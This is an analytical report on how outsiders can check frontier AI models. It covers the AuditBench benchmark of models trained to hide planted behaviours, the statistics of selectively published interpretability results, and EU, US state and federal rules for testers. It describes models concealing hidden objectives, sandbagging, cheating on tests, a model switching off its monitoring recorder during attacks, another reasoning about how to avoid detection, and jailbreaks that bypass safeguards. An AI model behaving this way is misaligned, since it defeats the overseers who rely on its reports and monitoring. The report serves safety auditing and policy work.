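The Google DeepMind team later proposed judging interpretability methods by how well they perform on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen to stand in for safety goals that nobody can measure directly. This is a sensible response to a field with many appealing demonstrations, but a proxy can stop resembling the real goal without anyone noticing.

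### AuditBench

The largest test with known answers, *AuditBench*, is a proxy task of this kind. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta. The behaviours included secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Marks and colleagues had run a similar exercise with a single model and human teams. AuditBench has 56 models and uses an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat it for each new tool.

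The 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models to keep them secret. Half of the models learned a behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. They trained half of the models only on examples of good concealment. For the other half, they also penalised examples of confession, which worked better.

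The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Kind of tool | Success rate |
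|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 35.5 per cent |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0 per cent |
| Generating the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2 per cent |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6 per cent |
| The same three tools without help | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0 per cent |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9 per cent |
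| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 per cent |

The best tools were black-box, meaning they did not look inside the model. In text completion, the investigator gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual conversation format, and the model may then reveal things it learned to hide as an assistant. A developer's ordinary service may not offer these tools, so external testers might still have to ask for them.

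The five white-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools slightly lowered the success rate, by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

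Averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the easiest version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in 8, because it could use features about regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. A tool that describes activations in words raised the number to 14, and two of the black-box tools with help reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that flattered only Anthropic researchers. Having these models generate the user's next message worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

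An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool provides it. Some models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoders showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering caused a different mistake. The steered models often confessed to problems they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

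Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that better use of the tools could improve these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and an experienced researcher might have recognised what the programming features meant. On the other hand, 10 guesses is generous, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves clear traces in the activations. The main results all come from one base model. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often Anthropic or anyone else would catch a real problem. They are more useful for showing how much the success rate depends on the kind of model and the kind of problem.

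Testers sometimes need to examine a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests. A model's responses may show no sign of an ability it is hiding, however varied the prompts.

### Why a clean result is weaker than a positive one

Interpretability methods have done best when researchers knew roughly what to look for. They have detected a model's recognition that it is being tested, its representation of an action as risky, and planted behaviours it learned from written descriptions of them. They have done worse with behaviours that models learned from examples and then learned to conceal. That process may be closer to how a real hidden objective would arise.

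Suppose the specialists think there is a 20 per cent chance that their confidential model has a hidden behaviour. Their methods find such behaviours 22 per cent of the time, about the average for AuditBench's hardest models, and raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of models without one. The 5 per cent is an assumption, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the benchmark therefore cannot measure false alarms. If the methods find something, the probability of a hidden behaviour rises from 20 to about 52 per cent. If they find nothing, it falls only to about 17 per cent. Even with the 51 per cent success rate for the easiest models, it would fall only to about 11 per cent.

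Repeating the search helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because failures tend to share a cause. If each run had an independent 22 per cent chance of success, 10 runs would have a 92 per cent chance of finding the behaviour. But a tool that has no feature for the relevant concept will miss it in every run.

A positive result can also lead to better evidence, because it gives the specialists something specific to test, which a clean result does not. If a feature suggests that the model conceals its attacks, they can design a situation in which concealment would benefit the model and watch what it does. This might produce a transcript that convinces people who know nothing about activations.

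A developer can make a clean result more informative by measuring how often its methods miss behaviours that are present. Before examining the real model, it could plant various behaviours in copies of it and give these to investigators without telling them what was planted, along with some untouched copies to count false alarms. It could then publish the miss and false-alarm rates with the result. Finding nothing in the real model would be moderately reassuring, at least about behaviours of those kinds, if the investigators had found 9 of 10 planted behaviours, but it would mean very little if they had found 2 of 10.

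## What published interpretability results can and cannot replace

A developer that will not let outsiders test a confidential model can still publish what it found in the model's activations. Some of these publications are long and candid, but external evaluators do at least five useful things that no published interpretability evaluation does completely.

| What outside testing does | Does a published interpretability evaluation do it? | What is still missing |
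|---|---|---|
| Finds failures nobody was looking for | Partly | People whose suspicions differ from the developer's |
| Checks reported numbers | Not at all | Anyone outside the company who has seen the data |
| Removes the developer's interest from the judgement | Not at all | A judge with nothing to gain from a good result |
| Tries harder to bring out what the model can do | Partly | A tester with a reason to keep trying |
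| Lets others contest the conclusion | Partly | The means to run a rival analysis |

### The five functions

OpenAI says one purpose of third-party assessment is to protect against blind spots. Developers can find some of these themselves, as Anthropic did when its monitoring of Mythos Preview turned up episodes nobody had predicted, such as the emptied files. But a developer searches with its own list of concepts, and analyzing activations covers only the model. In 2025 an American government institute found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model operate a computer, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The institute's team at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but changed its mind after combining its knowledge of ordinary computer security with its knowledge of AI agents. The flaws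 were in the software around the model, so studying the model's activations would probably have missed them.

When a developer publishes a finding that steering raised a model's rate of misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent, readers have to take the figures on trust. Interpretability can change what a figure means, as it did for Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, but somebody still has to confirm that the company counted correctly. Cryptographic proofs might eventually tie such figures to particular weights, but existing proofs cover a model's answers, not an analysis of its activations.

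Published interpretability results also leave the developer's conflict of interest in place, because the same company trains the model, examines it, writes up the results and sells the product. A company can earn some trust by publishing results that embarrass it, as Anthropic has, but readers don't know which results it withheld. Outside testing only partly removes this conflict. An evaluator's report that needs the developer's approval is not much more trustworthy than a system card, although a second organisation would have to go along with any misleading account.

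A developer has the most natural advantages in elicitation. It has the weights, the computing power and the people who know the model best, and it can use steering to bring out behaviour that no prompt has produced. But it also has a launch date, which gives it a reason to stop once it has a tolerable answer. Activations are a poor guide to how far a determined attacker would get. In the case of the three specialists, even if the developer published all the model's activations from 48 failed attacks on the practice network, readers would still not know whether some of those attacks would have succeeded with a better tool.

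Readers can contest a published conclusion when the fault is in the reasoning. For example, they can compare Anthropic's careful account of the credentials episode with its later statement that the model "is aware" of its transgressions, and object to the word "aware". But they cannot test a different explanation on the same activations. If the developer concludes that its model switched off the recorder only to free up memory, a sceptic can call this implausible but cannot run the probe that might settle the question.

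### The case for disclosure

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposed that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He expected the disclosures to help companies learn from each other and to show the public which companies behaved more responsibly. He opposed mandating the tests themselves, at least at that stage, because the practice was so new that it was unclear what a law should require.

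Amodei's disclosure proposal is narrower than it may now appear, because a company could comply by describing its practices without publishing any results. He also did not offer disclosure as a substitute for outside testers, and 17 months later he promised to let them into Anthropic.

His essay does make a good argument for wanting interpretability results, which is that a model's outputs are unreliable evidence about deceit. He compared questioning a model to test for deceit with asking a man whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but nobody would rely on it. If the relevant evidence is inside the model and the developer lets no one else look there, outsiders have only the developer's own account.

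A developer can publish the details of an interpretability method, including how it built a probe, which texts it used, how often the probe raised false alarms and what happened under steering, without enabling anyone to reconstruct the model's weights. Other safety evidence is harder to publish. METR's most informative evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic might have helped a rival speed up, so Anthropic removed most of it. A rival gains much less from learning that a feature for security risks was active while a model searched for credentials.

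Interpretability can also reveal causes of a model's behavior that aren't visible in its outputs. Anthropic gives two examples from its natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that the model was working out how to avoid detection. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Black-box testers could have seen both behaviors but would have had to guess the causes.

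The language example is better evidence than the cheating example, even though the fault was less serious, because researchers followed the descriptions to training data that they could examine separately. The account of the cheating depends more on the verbaliser's output. Readers would have much more reason to believe a developer that published the whole chain from symptom to description to training data than one that published only a striking description.

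Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, makes a similar argument from a failure at OpenAI. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI learned of the problem from users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* blames black-box testing, which had given OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. That may be right, but the episode shows only that the existing tests failed, not that Goodfire's methods would have caught the flattery. Goodfire also has an obvious interest in saying they would have.

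Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' design so that they can compute for longer before producing each token of their chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less of their reasoning readable. External evaluators, including METR in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, have relied heavily on chains of thought. If chains of thought become less informative, a developer's analysis of activations will be more useful, and so will outsiders' access to those activations.

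### The case against relying on it

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) opens with a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found that parts of its brain predicted social emotions, a result caused by a misuse of statistics. According to the paper, several popular interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations for untrained networks with random weights.

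A reader of a system card cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is a spurious result, like the dead salmon's. The developer could help by running the same analysis on a network with random weights and reporting both results. If a "concealment" feature appears about as often in the random network, finding it in the real model means little. More generally, the paper recommends that researchers test each finding against explicit alternative explanations and state their uncertainty. Few readers could run these tests or estimate the uncertainty themselves, because they lack the model's activations.

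A clean scan also covers only what the developer can detect. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, it had identified about 3 per cent of the concepts. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, which looks ambitious given the low success rates on AuditBench's hardest models.

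Amodei cited as evidence of progress the exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that those teams' success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. AI investigators equipped with natural language autoencoders have since traced a model's misalignment to its cause without the training data, according to the method's developers. This weakens the objection, but a published success can still depend more on the team's other evidence than on the method being reported.

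A published result is also weaker evidence if the researchers knew the answer when they chose the method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a contest in which investigators tried to identify models that were deliberately performing badly. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising only after the contest, when the researchers knew which models these were. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge. Much of what developers publish has the same weakness, because the analysis starts from an incident that somebody had already noticed.

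Ordinary test results are already hard for readers to check. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a tool for recording AI evaluations in a common form and applies it to 101,843 results for 5,816 models. It finds systematic gaps in reporting, and argues that readers cannot reliably identify what a report leaves out or trace a general claim to its evidence. Interpretability results are harder to check because there are more steps between the evidence and the claim. Researchers have to choose the layer, the texts, the feature, the feature's name and the steering strength, and a different choice at any step might have changed the conclusion.

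### A clean result chosen from three

Selection can spoil a publication in which every word is true. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden problem. An interpretability analysis catches such a problem 60 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models that have none. If the developer commits itself to one analysis in advance and the result is clean, the chance of a hidden problem becomes:

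(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5 per cent

Now let the developer run three independent analyses and publish a clean one if it gets any. A model with a hidden problem escapes a clean report only if all three analyses catch it, and the chance of that is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. The other 78.4 per cent of the time, the developer has a clean result to publish. For a sound model it almost always has one, since the chance of three false alarms is only 0.05³. The calculation becomes:

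(0.10 × 0.784) / (0.10 × 0.784 + 0.90 × 0.999875) ≈ 8.0 per cent

The published page could be identical whether the analysis was fixed or chosen from three. Across 1,000 such models, the fixed analysis would yield 895 clean reports, 40 of them wrong, while choosing from three would yield 978, 78 of them wrong.

| What the developer ran | What it published | Chance of a hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
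| Nothing | Nothing | 10 per cent |
| One analysis, fixed in advance | One clean result | 4.5 per cent |
| Three analyses | One clean result, chosen afterwards | 8.0 per cent |
| Ten analyses | One clean result, chosen afterwards | 9.9 per cent |
| Three analyses | All three, and all clean | 0.8 per cent |
| Three analyses | All three, with one clean and two alarms | 87 per cent |

An honest developer can end up in the third row. If its first analysis raises an alarm, the alarm has a 43 per cent chance of being false, so the developer has a legitimate reason to try another method. If the second analysis raises no alarm, the developer may sincerely believe that the first was a mistake and leave it out.

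The figures for several analyses assume that the analyses are independent, which real ones rarely are. If all three had exactly the same blind spots and false alarms, they would give the same result, so choosing which to publish would do no harm and publishing all three would add nothing. Real analyses fall between full independence and complete overlap, so three clean results should reassure readers less than the 0.8 per cent suggests.

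### Making disclosure easier to check

The easiest remedy is to fix the analysis in advance, so that no one can adjust the claim to match the result. A developer could write down the claim it will test, the method, the layers it will examine and the result that would count as a warning sign. It could then publish a hash of the document while keeping the plan secret. OpenAI already holds that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test was designed for.

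A developer could cheat by running the analysis privately before publishing a "plan" for it. To make this harder, it should publish the hash before the checkpoint exists. Nobody can analyse weights that don't exist yet, although an earlier checkpoint might give a good idea of the answer. Fixed plans also don't cover surprises such as the emptied files, so developers should keep exploring, but they should label those findings as exploratory and not count an exploration that finds no problems as a passed test.

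Publishing failed analyses addresses selective reporting more directly. The failures should include both analyses that raised an alarm and analyses that produced nothing anyone could interpret, because a developer that omits the second group will make its tools look more reliable than they are. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a list is complete, but one external evaluator under an NDA could compare it with the company's records of computing jobs and publish one sentence on whether they matched, which would reveal nothing useful to a rival.

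Readers also need error rates to do the calculations above. If a developer measures them with planted faults, it should let outsiders choose the faults, since it knows which ones its tools find easily. The outsiders could do this without the model's weights by sending examples of the bad behaviour to one team at the company. That team would train copies of the model on those examples and pass the copies to a separate team of investigators.

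The precision of the estimated success rate depends heavily on the number of copies. If investigators find 6 planted faults out of 10, the best estimate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. In the example, the chance of a hidden problem after one clean analysis could then be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.9 per cent. If investigators find 60 out of 100, the range for that chance narrows to 3.4 to 5.6 per cent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had only ten test models and claims no quantitative guarantees.

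Even a precise rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow training, and that results can vary a lot with how they do it. Nobody yet knows whether a tool that works on planted behaviours will also work on those that arise naturally. The paper measures a tool by how much better an AI agent's predictions are with it than without it. Developers could apply a similar test to their own explanations. An explanation of why a model switched off its recorder should imply when it will do so again, and the three specialists could test that prediction with black-box access. If the developer blames a shortage of memory, the specialists could give the model plenty of memory and see whether it leaves the recorder on.

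Developers can release their code and repeat the analysis on an open-weight model. Anthropic did this for circuit tracing, which produces a graph of some of the steps a model took towards an answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first activate a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Anthropic's library generates these graphs for popular open-weight models, and the company has also released the code for its natural language autoencoders.

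Others have used this openness. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, repeated and extended the circuit-tracing work. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a mechanism its researchers already understood, which is a sensible test because they could compare the graph with the right answer.

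A replication of this kind can show that the method works and that the published description is complete enough to follow, but it cannot confirm a finding about a closed model. That requires repeating the analysis on the closed model itself. Evidence that an open-weight model represents Texas before answering "Austin" does not show what Mythos Preview represented while it searched for credentials. The most worrying behaviour may also appear only in models more capable than any with public weights.

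### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Outside specialists could do this under an NDA, and by late 2026 Goodfire was nearly in a position to do so. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse models during training. Goodfire calls the work "model forensics", according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese technology news report. Its researchers will have access to internal signals from training runs and look for problems that conventional monitoring may miss.

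Goodfire can study a model while the developer can still change its training, using methods that black-box testers cannot use. Few outsiders have had such an opportunity. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that such access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Goodfire seems better placed to find unexpected failures than to perform any of the other four functions.

Goodfire is less well placed to tell the public whether OpenAI's claims are true. OpenAI says its own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's assessments and will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses, but the announcement does not commit it to examining a particular claim or reporting on everything it examines. Apollo, by contrast, has promised two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. Mowshowitz thought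 Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. According to NPR, Korbak made the same distinction for the whole programme, contrasting auditors who have an employee's access with people "hired to do a specific job".

Goodfire's business interests complicate matters. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer, while staff were trying to understand the company's security breaches. The acquisition price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers believed the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

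Turning down that much money is some evidence that OpenAI does not control Goodfire. But Goodfire refused for a commercial reason, and a company that hopes to sell to every large developer has an incentive to avoid embarrassing any of them. Anthropic's stake is probably a smaller concern. Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025, apparently as part of the $50 million round for which Goodfire lists it among several investors.

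None of this makes the work less useful to OpenAI. A company that wants to repair its models needs specialists who will report problems early and in detail, and they may do this more freely if they are not also writing for the public. But Goodfire's involvement does not confirm whatever OpenAI later publishes about its models' internals.

A contract for that purpose could be short. Suppose a developer reports that removing a "concealment" direction stopped its model from switching off the recorder, and that equally large changes in random directions did not. The three specialists would repeat the experiment on the same checkpoint, using their own code and their own random directions. The contract would let them publish one line on whether they got the same result. Competitors would gain nothing from that line, but readers would learn whether the developer had made a mistake or reported a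 lucky run.

Even an exact repeat of the developer's analysis would miss the same problems, so the chance of a hidden problem in the earlier example would stay at about 4.5 per cent. The contract should therefore let the specialists run one further analysis, which they choose before seeing the model. If that analysis were independent of the developer's and equally accurate, a second clean result would lower the chance to about 1.9 per cent.

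## What the law requires of developers and protects in testers

A developer can end a voluntary test by ending its work with the testers. If the law requires the test, the developer may still be able to change testers, but it has to give someone access and can face a penalty for refusing. The public does not necessarily learn more, because a law can require a developer to show officials everything and still let it publish very little.

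### The European Union

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether the developer is obeying the law, if the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a risk large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing, so the developer does not choose them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

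Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. If the three specialists tested their confidential model as the Commission's experts, the developer could not dismiss them. They might still have no more freedom to publish than under an NDA, though officials rather than the company would decide what they could publish.

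The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, leaves more to the developer. Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, has to give them only "appropriate" access, information and time. The developer sends its full report on the model to the Commission's AI Office and publishes at most a summary.

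The Code offers more protection to people who test a model after release. Signatories promise some outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find. Signatories normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, a limit missing from the reported private agreements of autumn 2026. These promises cover models already on the market, so they would not help anyone testing a model that the developer uses only internally.

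### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report the extent to which they used outside evaluators for each new model. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

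SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI was not required to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The outside investigation was therefore voluntary, which helps explain why OpenAI could limit the scope of that investigation.

Other state proposals concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have given developers a reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors. Transformer reported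 that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, endorsed an Illinois bill to verify that companies follow their own safety policies. This would address the main weakness of laws like SB 53, which have developers describe their own precautions but do not require anyone outside the company to check them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further if Congress passed it. As introduced in July 2026, it provides for two kinds of outside check. Under one, every large developer of frontier models would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

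Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are good enough. An audit of compliance cannot show this, because a company can faithfully follow a weak plan. The assessment would also cover models the company uses only internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verification organizations.

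The developer would have to give this organisation unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality rules, and the report would have to describe any important limits on access. At least every six months, the organisation would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would prevent the developer from softening the report before officials saw it, which might happen under a contract that lets the developer review a draft.

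The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets, personal information, details of its precautions against risk, and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each removal would have to be reasonably necessary, and the public copy would have to describe and justify it. The federal attorney general or the attorney general of a participating state could ask the Under Secretary to review a removal against the original report. The organisation that wrote the report could not request this review. It could refer a violation to the attorney general, but that process is poorly suited to disputing a single deleted number.

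Suppose the three specialists worked for such an organisation when they found that their model had switched off its recorder in 5 of its 12 successful attacks. The Under Secretary would receive the whole finding, and if the developer removed the count from the public copy, an official who had seen it could object. This arrangement is considerably better than a contract with an approval right, but it depends on an official being willing to object.

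The bill also allows some secrecy. Journalists could not use freedom of information law to obtain the assessment reports that officials hold. If a developer supplied a model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could send its report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing the report until the model's wider release, so officials could know about the model's dangers without the public knowing that it existed.

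The developer would choose which licensed organisation to hire, and the bill does not expressly stop it from switching to another after a critical report. The Under Secretary could revoke an organisation's licence if its clients turned out to be unsafe, and could order a further assessment to check an earlier one. These powers would discourage leniency, but the licensing rules would have to address the commercial pressure to be lenient in more detail.

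Developers that broke the assessment rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company just over the revenue threshold averages about $4.6 million a day in revenue, so it could lose more than a fifth of that by refusing access. A company ten times as large could lose about 2 per cent, which it might accept to protect a valuable secret. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which may work better than a fine against the largest companies.

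#### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December.

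The bill's effect on state laws became a major obstacle. The original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in areas that include third-party audits. On 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits of the use of AI to build better AI, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats won both chambers in November, so she may not need him, but any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January has to start again.

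If the bill passed and everyone used all the time allowed, the public would wait more than two years for the first assessments. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable licence was issued, developers would have a year to hire an organisation, and the first report might take another six months.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Its terms resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

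The voluntary accord can still be useful. It took effect without legislation from Congress, and a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment. But an auditor the company refuses to admit has nobody to appeal to, and the company risks embarrassment only if outsiders learn of the refusal.

| Rule | Who can require a test | Who chooses the tester | What the public must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
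| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | No report |
| EU Code of Practice, before release | Nobody, but signatories promise one | Developer | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Developer, if it uses one | The developer's framework, and how far it used outside evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, for the largest developers | Congress, through the Act itself; the Under Secretary can order extra tests | Developer, from licensed organisations | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
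| White House Accord | Nobody | Company | Nothing that a court can enforce |

### Government testers

The British and American government institutes mostly test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute, UK AISI, is not a regulator and does not decide whether a model may be released.

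These relationships can still provide excellent access. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and test versions of models with protections removed. OpenAI describes the work as a continuing collaboration not tied to a single launch, which spares the institute some of the rush of testing in the last week before release. A developer may also be more willing to share secrets with officials who already handle classified information than with a nonprofit that also works for its rivals.

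The institutes publish some results that developers would probably not have publicised themselves. For example, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that helped its researchers take over another user's agent in 50 per cent of attempts, according to CyberScoop. UK AISI disclosed that its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that bypassed its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed the fix.

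Public disclosure is not the main job of government AI institutes. UK AISI says it works with developers on safeguards to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. An institute could do both without telling the public anything, so officials may know that a model failed a test when its customers do not.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. But voters cannot blame a minister for ignoring a warning they never heard about. The secrecy also divides governments. Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried about being disadvantaged because Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and UK AISI.

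The institutes could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the models they tested, with the test dates and whether each developer fixed the serious faults the institutes found. Attackers would learn very little from this, especially if the institutes waited for a fix before publishing. The list would also show which tests produced no public report.

### Bank examination

American bank examiners work under much stronger laws and publish even less about individual institutions. They can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site continuously. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and it normally cannot withhold a document from them by calling it a trade secret.

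Bank examiners' reports and the rating they give each bank are confidential, and the bank itself may not reveal its rating. The public sees the bank's quarterly accounts and final enforcement orders. The reports and ratings are secret partly because news of a poor rating could lead depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. This argument for confidentiality is weaker for AI developers, which face no close equivalent of a bank run.

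Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though examiners with access to the bank had found many of its problems. They had not forced the bank to fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the following month, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Most depositors did not know about the warnings. Publishing them might have caused the run sooner, but because they were secret, nobody outside could press the examiners to act.

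People can tolerate the secrecy of bank ratings partly because they don't have to judge a bank's safety themselves. The government insures deposits up to $250,000, and regulators can order a bank to change its practices or close it. AI users have no comparable insurance, and UK AISI cannot order a developer to do anything. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to the banking system by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A government that wants to keep test results as secret as bank ratings should first give similar powers to its testers or the officials who receive their reports.

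### What an NDA cannot forbid

An NDA does not stop a tester from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities in confidence. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals, including outside evaluators and employees, from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret confidentially to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Companies are supposed to mention this protection in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If they don't, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from anyone they failed to notify.

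The protection does not cover disclosures to a journalist or to a colleague at another evaluator. It gives immunity under trade secret law but does not expressly mention claims for breach of contract. American courts are, however, generally reluctant to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime to officials. The protection also applies only to suspected violations of the law, and a dangerous model may not involve one.

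The specialists would face this difficulty with their finding about the recorder. No law forbids a model to switch off a program during a test, but the developer had told the public that its monitoring would catch such attacks. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the claim concerned a catastrophic risk and the developer knew it was wrong, the specialists might have a suspected violation to report. A law that requires developers to be truthful can therefore help testers, even if it never mentions them, by giving them something they may lawfully report to an official. They should still consult a lawyer first, which the trade secrets law also allows.

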